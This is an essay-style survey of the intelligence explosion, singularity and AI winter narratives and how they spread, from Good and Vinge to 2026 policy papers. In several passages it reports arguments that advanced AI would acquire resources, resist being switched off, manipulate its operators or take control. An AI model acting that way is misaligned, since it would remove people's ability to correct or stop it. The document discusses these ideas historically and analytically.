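# The intelligence explosion, the singularity and the AI winter as dominant narratives about AI

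## The three narratives and what it means for one to be dominant

Since the 1950s, scientists, novelists, journalists and investors have described where artificial intelligence (AI) will lead, and three of their stories recur so often that they frame much of the public debate. The first is the intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems building better AI systems. The second is the singularity, a hypothetical point after which technological change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee or control. The third, which is mostly told about the past, is the AI winter, a period in which confidence in AI and funding for it collapse after inflated expectations.

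The intelligence explosion, the singularity and the AI winter are narratives, meaning stories with actors, a sequence of events and a moral, from which people learn what AI is and where it leads. Each also contains claims about the world. Whether those claims are true does not depend on how far the story has spread, and the two questions need different evidence.

### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence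 far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good briefly answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody need build a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that it was easier, but replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, so human level is not a natural place to stop. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Later writers use the term recursive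 self-improvement for the feedback loop in which each AI system helps to design a more capable successor.

It follows almost trivially from the definition that the machine "could design better machines". It is harder to show that an explosion would follow, because a machine might design one that is only slightly better. The philosopher David Chalmers makes the missing premise explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that AI of at least human level will exist, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and that superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, will follow soon after that. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of inclination, or deliberate prevention. The final step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate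 increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on that thesis. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers mentions a hundredfold increase as a possible threshold for superintelligence. If returns diminish instead, so that a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on, the machines never stop improving but never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. Both sequences fit Good's premise that each machine can design a better one, but only the first is an explosion.

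The thesis might also fail because intelligence has a ceiling, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. A more basic objection is that "intelligence" may not be a single quantity that can be measured and compared across machines. Chalmers responds by restating the argument without the word, in terms of any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. If systems that program better can create systems that program better still, programming ability will explode, and so will any abilities that increase with it. Which abilities those are is a separate question, but he thinks scientific ability is more likely to be one of them than happiness.

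Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the feedback loop into three by what AI systems improve: software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop will probably be automated first and has the shortest delays, while chip production has to wait for new factories. An explosion might need only the software loop, software and chip technology together, or all three. This division makes Good's argument easier to test, because each loop has its own delays and may reach diminishing returns at a different point.

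A narrative also needs a moral, and Good's premises can support either a hopeful one or a frightening one. He opened his paper by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. A few pages later, he wrote that the machine would be worth perhaps a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that its value could be positive or negative because the human race might become redundant.

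### The singularity

Many people use "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms. Chalmers, in a later reply to commentators, defined both as a rapid rise to superintelligence through successive generations of machines. The terms are still worth distinguishing, because an intelligence explosion is a mechanism within AI research, while a singularity is about onlookers no longer being able to foresee or control what happens.

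In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), Amnon Eden of the Sapience Project, a London think tank, found that every careful account includes acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

Acceleration means that the growth rate of some quantity keeps rising, though writers disagree about which quantity. Good means intelligence, the inventor Ray Kurzweil means computation per dollar, and others mean economic output. Acceleration alone doesn't imply a special moment, since an ordinary exponential curve has no point at which it breaks. The mathematics does produce a break in one version, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …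 = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, although physical limits would stop the process long before then.

In the singularity narrative, the turning point in human history is a discontinuity. Eden traces the image to black holes, whose event horizons hide what happens inside from outside observers. The change may take hours or decades, but people cannot foresee what comes after it. The usual explanation is superintelligence, since people cannot predict the choices of minds far beyond their own. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised the term "singularity", thought superintelligence was indispensable to the idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he credited the mathematician John von Neumann with using the word earlier, but thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind and so had missed the essence of the singularity.

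It is possible to accept some of these ingredients and reject others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose work Eden reviews, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because he sees no reason, on a cosmic scale, to rank the arrival of superintelligence above earlier leaps in complexity. The ingredients can even conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted believers into three schools whose modest claims support one another but whose strong claims are at odds. For example, anyone who extends today's trend in computing power to forecast the year 2099 assumes that the future is predictable, which Vinge's school denies, and that progress will keep its present pace after machines outthink people, which Good's school denies.

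By 2026 some people were using the word "singularity" to describe the present. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in July that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In November Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reported that Silicon Valley's leaders saw a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. This usage retains acceleration and some of the discontinuity, but it does not require superintelligence. If superintelligence is absent, what it describes is not a singularity by Vinge's definition.

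### The AI winter

The AI winter story has a simpler plot. Researchers or companies promise more than their methods can deliver. When the results disappoint, sponsors withdraw their money, and the field shrinks until a new method revives the promises. The seasonal metaphor suggests that the cycle will repeat, so people use the story to predict the future as well as to describe the past.

Evidence for the early links is easy to find. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus complaining in 1972 of daily reports that computers would soon take over people's jobs, and adds that usable breakthroughs were missing in the 1960s and 1970s. Chalmers describes the history of AI as a long series of optimistic predictions by the pioneers of one method after another, followed by disappointment and reassessment. Good predicted that, more probably than not, someone would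 build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

Promises followed by disappointment amount to an AI winter only if the disappointment causes sponsors to cut funding. Budgets can fall for reasons unrelated to AI's performance, and a disappointed sponsor may keep paying. Showing that disappointment led to cuts therefore requires separate evidence, from funding records and from what officials wrote when they made their decisions.

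A failed forecast does not refute the other two narratives either. Good's missed date counts against his timing but not his premises. Chalmers thought the record of failed predictions should change people's expectations, but he was unsure what lesson to draw from it and still put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half.

### Frames, imaginaries and existential risk

Scholars who study these stories also use terms that are easy to confuse with "narrative". A frame is a shared scheme of interpretation that makes some features of an issue stand out and others recede. A sociotechnical imaginary is a collectively held, publicly performed picture of a desirable or feared future tied to a technology. The idea comes from Sang-Hyun Kim and Sheila Jasanoff. Their own definition, quoted in *Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024), covers only desirable futures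 and adds that institutions must have stabilised the vision. Existential risk, a different sort of concept, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lecture to economists, bankers and policymakers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok. The narrative in Clark's *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026) starts with AI systems that have begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously, and leads to rapid change across society. Its moral is that people can share in the benefits if they act with foresight and restraint. The frame is shared benefit, which emphasizes how benefits are distributed more than the dangers, and Clark wrote that he would expand on the risks in later issues of his newsletter. A speaker could tell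 the same story in a security frame and focus on misuse.

The lecture did not by itself create an imaginary. Finance ministries and central banks would have to adopt its picture as their own and keep performing it in strategies, budgets and speeches by people other than Clark. Existential risk is a possible outcome, and its probability does not depend on which frame Clark chose for his audience.

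### Four senses of dominance

To call a narrative dominant may be to say any of four things, which the table sets beside the evidence that bears on each.

| Sense | What it means | Evidence that can test it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in texts | The narrative appears more often than its rivals in a defined body of writing, film or speech | Counts and classifications of texts | Whether authors endorse the story and readers believe it |
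| Belief among a group | Many members of a named group accept its claims | Surveys and interviews; experiments on whether exposure changes minds | Whether the believers act on it |
| Power to set the agenda | Its questions are the ones that experts, editors or officials take up first | Programmes of meetings and hearings, citation networks, the timing of debates | Whether the discussion changes a decision |
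| Influence on laws and money | Legislators and funders act differently because of it | Statutes and their drafts, budgets, grant records | Whether they would have done the same anyway |

A narrative can rank high in one of these senses and low in another. Chalmers observed in 2010 that discussion of the singularity had taken place largely in internet forums, popular media and books, and workshops run by an independent institute, while academic philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had mostly ignored it. A count of popular texts from that time would have found many mentions of the singularity, but a poll of professors would probably have found little interest. His remark is an informed impression rather than a measurement, but it shows why evidence that a narrative is dominant in one sense can't be used in place of evidence for another.

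Even within a single sense of the term, whether a narrative is dominant depends on the sources examined. Bory and colleagues distinguish "strong" AI narratives, about machines with humanlike or superhuman faculties, from "weak" ones, about systems that already exist. From their reading of the literature, they conclude that strong narratives largely dominate science fiction, while non-fiction usually deals with weak ones. A researcher who samples films and one who samples newspapers could therefore disagree about which kind is more common, and both could be right about their samples.

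Agenda power is the hardest of the four to observe. Rehak argues that narratives about AI shape which questions people can ask about it and which practical judgments seem available to them, and that this eventually affects design and regulation. If so, a story might matter most where nobody mentions it, because everyone has already accepted its assumptions. Clark's lecture is easier to study. It is one item in a count of the year's texts on AI, but its audience was full of people who decide what finance ministries discuss. Only later agendas can show whether they discussed it when they went home.

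### Why a story spreads and whether it is true

Evidence from archives, surveys or budgets may explain why people hold a belief, but explaining a belief does not show that it is false. Philosophers call the mistake of assuming otherwise the genetic fallacy.

Rehak's article makes claims both about why a narrative spreads and about what machines can do. He suggests that people keep discussing artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI as versatile as a human being, partly because companies have business motives and partly because such machines are central to science fiction. This explanation may well be correct. He also holds that language models can only recombine their input texts statistically. That claim dated quickly, since a year later Clark was describing AI at work on the frontier of science. Its failure doesn't weaken his explanation of why the narrative spreads, and that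 explanation wouldn't have supported the technical claim even if the claim had held up.

A speaker's motives affect how much weight their testimony deserves. Altman runs a company that sells AI, so his claim that the singularity has arrived is weaker evidence than the same claim from somebody with nothing to gain. But a listener who ignores his claim completely has no more reason to think it false than before he made it.

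Ridicule fails for the same reason. Eden complains that critics of AI risk attack the plots of films and then treat the subject as illegitimate. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky lists a mocking fourth meaning of "singularity", the religion of some crazy nerds, and objects that this doesn't address any of the actual theses. Chalmers takes a more demanding approach. He sets out the argument in premises, so that an opponent can see which ones to deny and what follows from denying them. He thinks the proportionality premise is the most open to attack.

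Being right also does not explain why an argument becomes popular. Good's argument had the same premises in 1965, when it was largely unappreciated, as it did when technology executives took up its vocabulary, so anyone explaining its fame has to look for something that changed in between.

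## How the intelligence explosion and the singularity reached a wide audience

Good's argument and the word "singularity" began separately in the 1950s, and for decades few people outside science fiction took up either. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that they had become widely popular over the previous decade or so. By then the ideas had spread from mathematicians to a novelist, and then through popular books and an internet community to academic philosophers, changing at most of these steps.

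### An obituary and a computing annual

The term "singularity" comes from an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about how the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not go on as we know them. He gave the idea only one sentence, and did not connect it with intelligent machines or say which of the two men had chosen the word. Later accounts are more definite than Ulam's, and Eden writes that von Neumann "forecasted the arrival" of the singularity, although Ulam had reported only a conversation about how things appeared.

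Von Neumann had also made an argument close to the intelligence explosion. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he said that automata below a critical size can build only simpler automata, while above it the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2012), quotes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, in a timeline of early writing on the dangers of AI. Neither this passage nor Ulam's sentence connects explosive automata with a singularity in history.

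Good worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the war. The filmmaker James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two men discussed intelligent machines there. In 1951, Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. In a 1959 paper listed in lukeprog's timeline, Good wrote that people could set a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He wrote that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Barrat dates the birth of the intelligence explosion too late, to talks that Good gave in 1962, two years after IBM asked him to assess the Perceptron, an early neural network.

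In a chapter on the social effects of AI, Good (1962) imagined engineers working up from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one like the baby Newton. They could then teach that machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The result would be "an explosive development in science", whereas Good's 1965 paper describes an explosion of intelligence itself.

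That paper appeared in *Advances in Computers*, a specialist annual, and Good devoted much of it to a theory of how the brain works. Later writers usually quoted one paragraph. Barrat notes that they tended to omit the paper's opening sentence, about human survival, and the condition that the machine be docile. Omitting the condition makes a remark about control read like a promise of leisure. The web page *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, includes the opening sentence but ends the famous paragraph at "the last invention that man need ever make", before the condition.

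Good later changed his mind. In 1998 he wrote, in biographical notes for an award ceremony, that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the notes aloud, and Barrat obtained them from Good's former assistant after Good's death in 2009, too late to influence the writers who had already made the argument famous.

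### Vinge joins the word to the mechanism

Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Early internet users already knew him, and Kelly reports in *Singular Visionary* that many of them cited his novella *True Names* (1981) as an influence on their ideas about how the internet should work.

In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge lists a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 as his first in print on the singularity. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes him comparing the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The piece was partly about the problem this posed for novelists, who he thought could not write realistic stories about an interstellar future because they could not see past the singularity.

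Ten years later, Vinge took the idea to engineers in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version that winter. Vinge let anyone copy the whole text in any medium if they kept his notice, and it spread widely online.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge quoted Good's argument and added what he thought Good had left out, that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the wider range has not yet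 passed. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) stood by that range when friends asked whether the world was on schedule.

His central claim was more modest than its reputation. He called his vision "very narrow" in an interview with Kelly, which Elon University has excerpted online. He claimed that if people ever make machines as smart as themselves, machines smarter than any human will soon follow, and nobody can know what happens after that.

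### Kurzweil's promise

Hutter credits two books by Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), with popularizing the idea. Vinge had held that forecasting fails at the singularity, but Kurzweil extrapolated exponential trends in computing past that point and predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

This optimism rested on simple arithmetic. Computing power was doubling about every year and a half, and estimates of the brain's capacity clustered around 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, so a single computer would match a brain in 20 to 30 years, soon enough for many readers to expect to see it. Hutter thought this prospect had helped to set off the "singularity euphoria", though he found it hard to tell cause from effect. He also passed on a caution from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber about charts like Kurzweil's,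 which plot milestones in the history of life and technology that seem to come closer and closer together. People remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, so the milestones may bunch up towards the present even if progress is steady.

Kurzweil also changed who becomes superintelligent. In his version, people merge with their technology and share in the intelligence explosion. This removes much of Good's control problem, because no separate machine has to be kept docile. Eden distinguishes this from a scenario in which independent machines overtake people. Writers usually present the merger as a utopia where disease ends, and the independent machines as a threat to humanity's survival. The word "singularity" could refer to either scenario, and Eden complains that journalists mix them up.

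Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, talked with Kurzweil in 1998 and came away alarmed. In a 2000 essay in *Wired*, he argued that people should give up research into the most dangerous technologies. Hopeful and frightening versions of the story were both circulating well before Kurzweil's second book.

### The Singularity Institute and its forums

Enthusiasts worked out much of the argument in places few outsiders visited. The extropians mailing list, which began in 1991, attracted people who hoped that technology would transform the human condition. According to lukeprog, the list hosted hundreds of discussions whose ideas Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others later developed in public. Short restatements also helped spread the arguments. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published the reasoning behind the speed explosion in 1985, Yudkowsky condensed it into a few lines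 in 1996, and Hutter quoted Yudkowsky's version in an academic article.

In 1970 Good called for an association to consider the implications of ultraintelligent machines, and hoped that people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980. In 2000 Yudkowsky and two donors founded the Singularity Institute, something close to the association Good had wanted. At first they wanted to hasten the singularity, but Yudkowsky then concluded that an AI without carefully chosen goals could be lethal, and the institute turned to preventing that.

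In a paper, the Singularity Institute distinguished its position from both Kurzweil's and Hollywood's. Its staff suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would take new insight, not faster hardware, to solve. They dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and wrote that they were interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". The danger they saw was that an AI indifferent to people might divert scarce resources that people depend on.

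The institute nevertheless kept the word "singularity" and gave Kurzweil a platform. It held annual Singularity Summits from 2006 to 2012, and Hutter reports that attendance approached a thousand. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a forum where readers could follow the arguments between summits. In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the summit passed to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. From then on, people who told the story as a warning mostly avoided the word "singularity".

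### The struggle for academic respectability

Hutter called Chalmers's 2010 article the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal. Chalmers, already famous for his work on consciousness, had spoken at the 2009 summit, so he was a direct link between the enthusiasts and the philosophers. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* followed his article with a collection of replies, including Hutter's.

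Academic work made the idea of an intelligence explosion more precise and easier to doubt. Hutter asked what anyone would observe during one. If a society of programs had its computers, surroundings and thoughts all speed up at the same rate, its inhabitants would notice nothing unusual. People outside would soon be unable to follow events, and the whole process might look like noise to them, because highly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. If neither group would see intelligence explode, it is unclear in what sense an explosion would have happened.

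Hutter also considered whether intelligence has an upper limit. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that nobody can beat, however fast they think. Chess has one too, although no feasible computer could find it by searching every line of play. Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average performance across all possible environments, weighted towards simpler ones, and this measure has a maximum. People may be so far below the maximum that progress towards it would still look like an explosion, but Hutter could not rule out that they are close to it. He still predicted that this century might see a technological explosion worthy of the name singularity.

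Eden wrote about the same struggle from his experience as an organiser. He ran conference tracks on the singularity at European meetings on computing and philosophy in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010. Their conclusion was that a proper debate had yet to take place. He and three co-editors then invited supporters and critics to write for a volume that Springer published in 2013, with a short rebuttal after each essay. In 2016 he wrote that opponents had called the singularity the "rapture of the nerds", and that an American think tank had called Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" for their warnings.

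Hutter and Eden both had a stake in the subject. Hutter's own research was on general theories of machine intelligence, and he said he essentially agreed with Chalmers. Eden reports that no participant in his tracks thought AI risks should be ignored, but scholars who did think so had little reason to attend. Their accounts show that the subject had reached journals, conferences and academic publishers, but are weaker evidence of what philosophers and computer scientists in general thought.

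### Bostrom's warning

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July 2014, after some readers had waited years for it. In the comments under lukeprog's timeline, one reader recalls a workshop on the book after a conference in 2011, and lukeprog posts new estimates of the publication date as it slips.

Bostrom dropped the word "singularity", which he thought had gathered too many meanings and an air of techno-utopianism, but he kept the intelligence explosion and expressed it in a simple formula. A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the "optimisation power" applied to improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If the system does most of the improving itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, and linear if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence.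 The outcome therefore depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence grows, which is the same crux that Chalmers had identified in his proportionality thesis.

Bostrom's warning comes from two premises about goals, not from the formula, which Kurzweil could have accepted. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that most final goals give a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. His best-known illustration, from a 2003 paper, is a superintelligence that is told to make paperclips and turns the Earth into factories for them. Kurzweil expected greater intelligence to give people more of what they want, but Bostrom thought a machine would use it to pursue whatever its designers happened to specify.

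Most of these fears were old. In 1970 Good explained why people could not rely on switching off the power. The machine might recommend its own operators, choose older men who did not fear losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He wrote that people therefore had to watch its "motivation", as they did with politicians. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom turned scattered remarks like these into a systematic case and used surveys of AI researchers to suggest when the problem might arise. A university press published the book, and Musk recommended it on Twitter within weeks.

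### From books to public statements

In 2023 the warning appeared in petitions. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Neither text mentions a singularity or an intelligence explosion. Both include the outcome Bostrom described but not Good's mechanism, so people who expected AI to cause a catastrophe in some other way could also sign. The abstract of a 2024 policy article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned of "an irreversible loss of human control" and also used neither term. Bengio and Hinton had shared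 the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, and their names carried an authority that the Singularity Institute's never had.

*AI 2027* retold Good's brief argument for an intelligence explosion as a story with characters, a rival power and a timeline. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the online scenario with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows an imaginary company month by month as its AI systems take over its research and each generation helps to build the next. The story has two endings. In one, a race with China leads to human extinction, and in the other, the company slows down in time. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it.

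In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went beyond asking for a pause. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, the word Bostrom had used in his title, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. More than 1,500 people, including Hinton and Bengio, had signed the statement by the time BetaKit published *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. The institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* explained the older phrase as a way such a system might come about, and cautioned that companies have reasons to exaggerate.

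Meanwhile, company leaders revived the word "singularity", which Bostrom had abandoned. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that Musk had been saying since January that the singularity was under way. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in its "foothills", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred the term "the AI exponential". Axios defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. This definition applies Vinge's term to Good's feedback loop and omits the unknowable future that led Vinge to choose the term.

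Some scientists at the same companies were asking for restraint. Clark reprinted a statement in which chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Kahn (2026) reported on 8 September, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saw growing dangers and hoped the industry would slow down.

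Later that month Pachocki, Hinton, Bengio, Clark, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and 17 others published a paper for policymakers, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The phrase had already appeared in the title of a *Science* article in March, but in this paper leading scientists from universities and rival companies presented an intelligence explosion to governments as a problem to prepare for with reporting rules, audits and emergency plans. Olson (2026) reported on the paper in a news article on 28 September, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, and included its view that an explosion is far from certain.

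In 1965, Good described an intelligence explosion that begins once a machine surpasses every human at everything. Chan and colleagues instead begin with AI systems that take over a growing share of AI research, which may later lead to superhuman machines. This process can start with much less capable machines, so people can look for early signs of it in a company's records.

### Fiction, patrons, books or working technology

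Fiction took up these themes first. In a Karel Čapek play staged in 1921, robots destroy humanity, and in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a military computer improves itself and takes control of the planet. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, calls superintelligence a staple of science fiction. But such stories were plentiful for decades before the idea became popular, so they can't explain why it became popular when it did. The genre did produce Vinge, and it gave journalists images they still use. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* opens with a one-page story from 1954, and Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* opens with *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*. Good found the association with fiction a hindrance, and wrote that his remarks deserved emphasis "outside of science fiction".

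Some donations came early enough to have helped spread these ideas, but others did not. The investor Peter Thiel supported the Singularity Institute from 2006, the year of its first summit, and philanthropic money helped to found Bostrom's institute at Oxford in 2005. Vinge's essay, the extropians list and Kurzweil's first book came before this funding. In 2015, after *Superintelligence* had become well known, Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, of which $1.5 million was to go towards a centre led by Bostrom. His gift helped to pay for later work.

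The case that books brought these ideas to a wide audience is stronger, since the Singularity Summits began the year after *The Singularity Is Near* was published and Musk made his donation within months of *Superintelligence*. But Barrat's similar warning, written for a general audience and published in 2013, had less effect. Bostrom's academic standing and well-connected readers may have mattered as much as his arguments.

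The technology's success explains the second wave of interest well, but it cannot explain the first, which came before the neural-network breakthroughs of 2012. The 2023 letters came within seven months of ChatGPT's release, and the phrase "intelligence explosion" reached policymakers once companies could report that AI was writing most of their code. People still needed a story to make sense of the products, and Good's was available because a small community, with a few wealthy backers, had kept it in circulation for decades. The technology's success and that community's efforts together fit the dates better than any single cause.

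Dates and citations can link a paper to earlier work, but they can't show that the earlier work persuaded anyone. The first two references in Chan and colleagues' paper are to Good and Turing, and *AI 2027* appears further down the list. Yet the 22 authors may have become worried by watching their own systems and only afterwards looked up Good's argument. Parts of the record are also missing. Muehlhauser wrote that the early extropians discussions were private by agreement among the subscribers, and that opening them would require permission from everyone involved, which he thought nearly impossible to get. He said the public archive begins in 1998, but conceded that he had probably got the year wrong after a commenter found posts from 1996 and 1997 in it. Even a complete archive would include only the people who posted, and most people who read Kurzweil or Bostrom left no record of what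 they thought.

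## How the story of AI winters was made

The phrase "AI winter" was already circulating in 1984, when Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, used it to describe a disaster he did not expect to happen. He was speaking on a panel at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's conference in Austin, Texas. Funding for AI was growing rapidly at the time. The US military's research agency, DARPA, had launched a large programme called Strategic Computing the year before, Japan was building a "fifth generation" of computers, and big companies were opening AI groups.

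In the transcript, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), McDermott described a worst case five years ahead. DARPA's autonomous vehicles do not work, the Japanese government gets out of computing, every start-up fails and the large companies lose interest. Researchers cannot get money for anything connected with AI, so they hurriedly rename their projects. He said this condition was "called the 'AI Winter' by some", a play on the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. He thought neither this nor a milder version was very likely, but wanted researchers to prevent both by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

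The other speakers disagreed about whether disappointment would cost the field its funding. Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought it could. He said companies were staffing AI groups with people who barely knew the subject, and that when those groups failed, company presidents would complain to top Defense Department officials. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted that disappointment would have this effect. He considered four things customers might misjudge: what AI systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how often projects succeeded and how often finished systems erred. In each case he expected disappointed customers to become better informed and keep paying. Ron Ohlander of DARPA foresaw a shake-out among companies but thought government money would probably increase. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State predicted an "AI dusk".

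### From a worst case to a prophecy

Most readers meet a different version of this event. Wikipedia's article *AI winter*, as archived in 2014, attributes the warning to Schank and Marvin Minsky, the co-founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and describes both as survivors of a "winter" in the 1970s. An encyclopedia entry, *AI Winter* (2021), credits the two men with the phrase itself. *Exploring the impact of AI winter in AI history*, on the Indian government's AI portal INDIAai, repeats Wikipedia's sentence almost word for word and says the pair warned that disappointment was "unavoidable".

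Minsky was not on the panel. His name appears once in the transcript, when Mitchell Waldrop of *Science* magazine recalls that he and Minsky had sat on "the resource panel" at a seminar Isaac Asimov held earlier that week. A hasty reader may have confused the two panels, though this is a guess.

Another part of the common account is easier to trace. The encyclopedia entry credits Daniel Crevier, a Canadian AI researcher who published a history of the field in 1993, with describing a winter as a row of dominoes, in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders, and serious research stops. Wikipedia's article gives the same sequence. Schank argued something different in Austin, where he called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant".

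The retelling also added a winter in the 1970s, though everyone who used the word in Austin was talking about the future. One questioner recalled that DARPA had cut back its research on speech understanding in the later 1970s after the project came to be seen as a failure. Ohlander, who had not been at the agency then, had gathered that newer projects displaced it and that the bulk of the AI programme "stayed intact".

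### Counting heads in the 1970s

The earlier winter now often appears as fact, as in IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing who studied AI as an undergraduate, disputed it in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a December 2023 column in *Communications of the ACM*. The ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) is a society of computer scientists. In the 1970s, AI researchers shared news and abstracts mainly through its special interest group on AI, SIGART.

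SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on artificial intelligence, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, near the end of the supposedly worst years, it had 3,500. Membership grew by roughly 19 per cent a year before the supposed winter and 23 per cent a year during it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978, when one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART.

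Haigh's other measure was how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in Google's large collection of English-language texts. Growth in its use stalled in the mid-1960s, a period histories usually describe as a golden age, then recovered by 1970 and continued steadily to 1980.

These figures are hard to reconcile with a general retreat from AI, but neither measures funding. A researcher whose grant has just ended can still belong to an interest group, and a book can mention AI to attack it, as several did in those years. Haigh calls his figures a first step. He suspects that course enrolments, conference attendance and publications would show the same growth, but he has not counted them. Yearly figures for AI grants and contracts at each laboratory through the decade would test directly whether funding fell.

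### What Lighthill was asked to do

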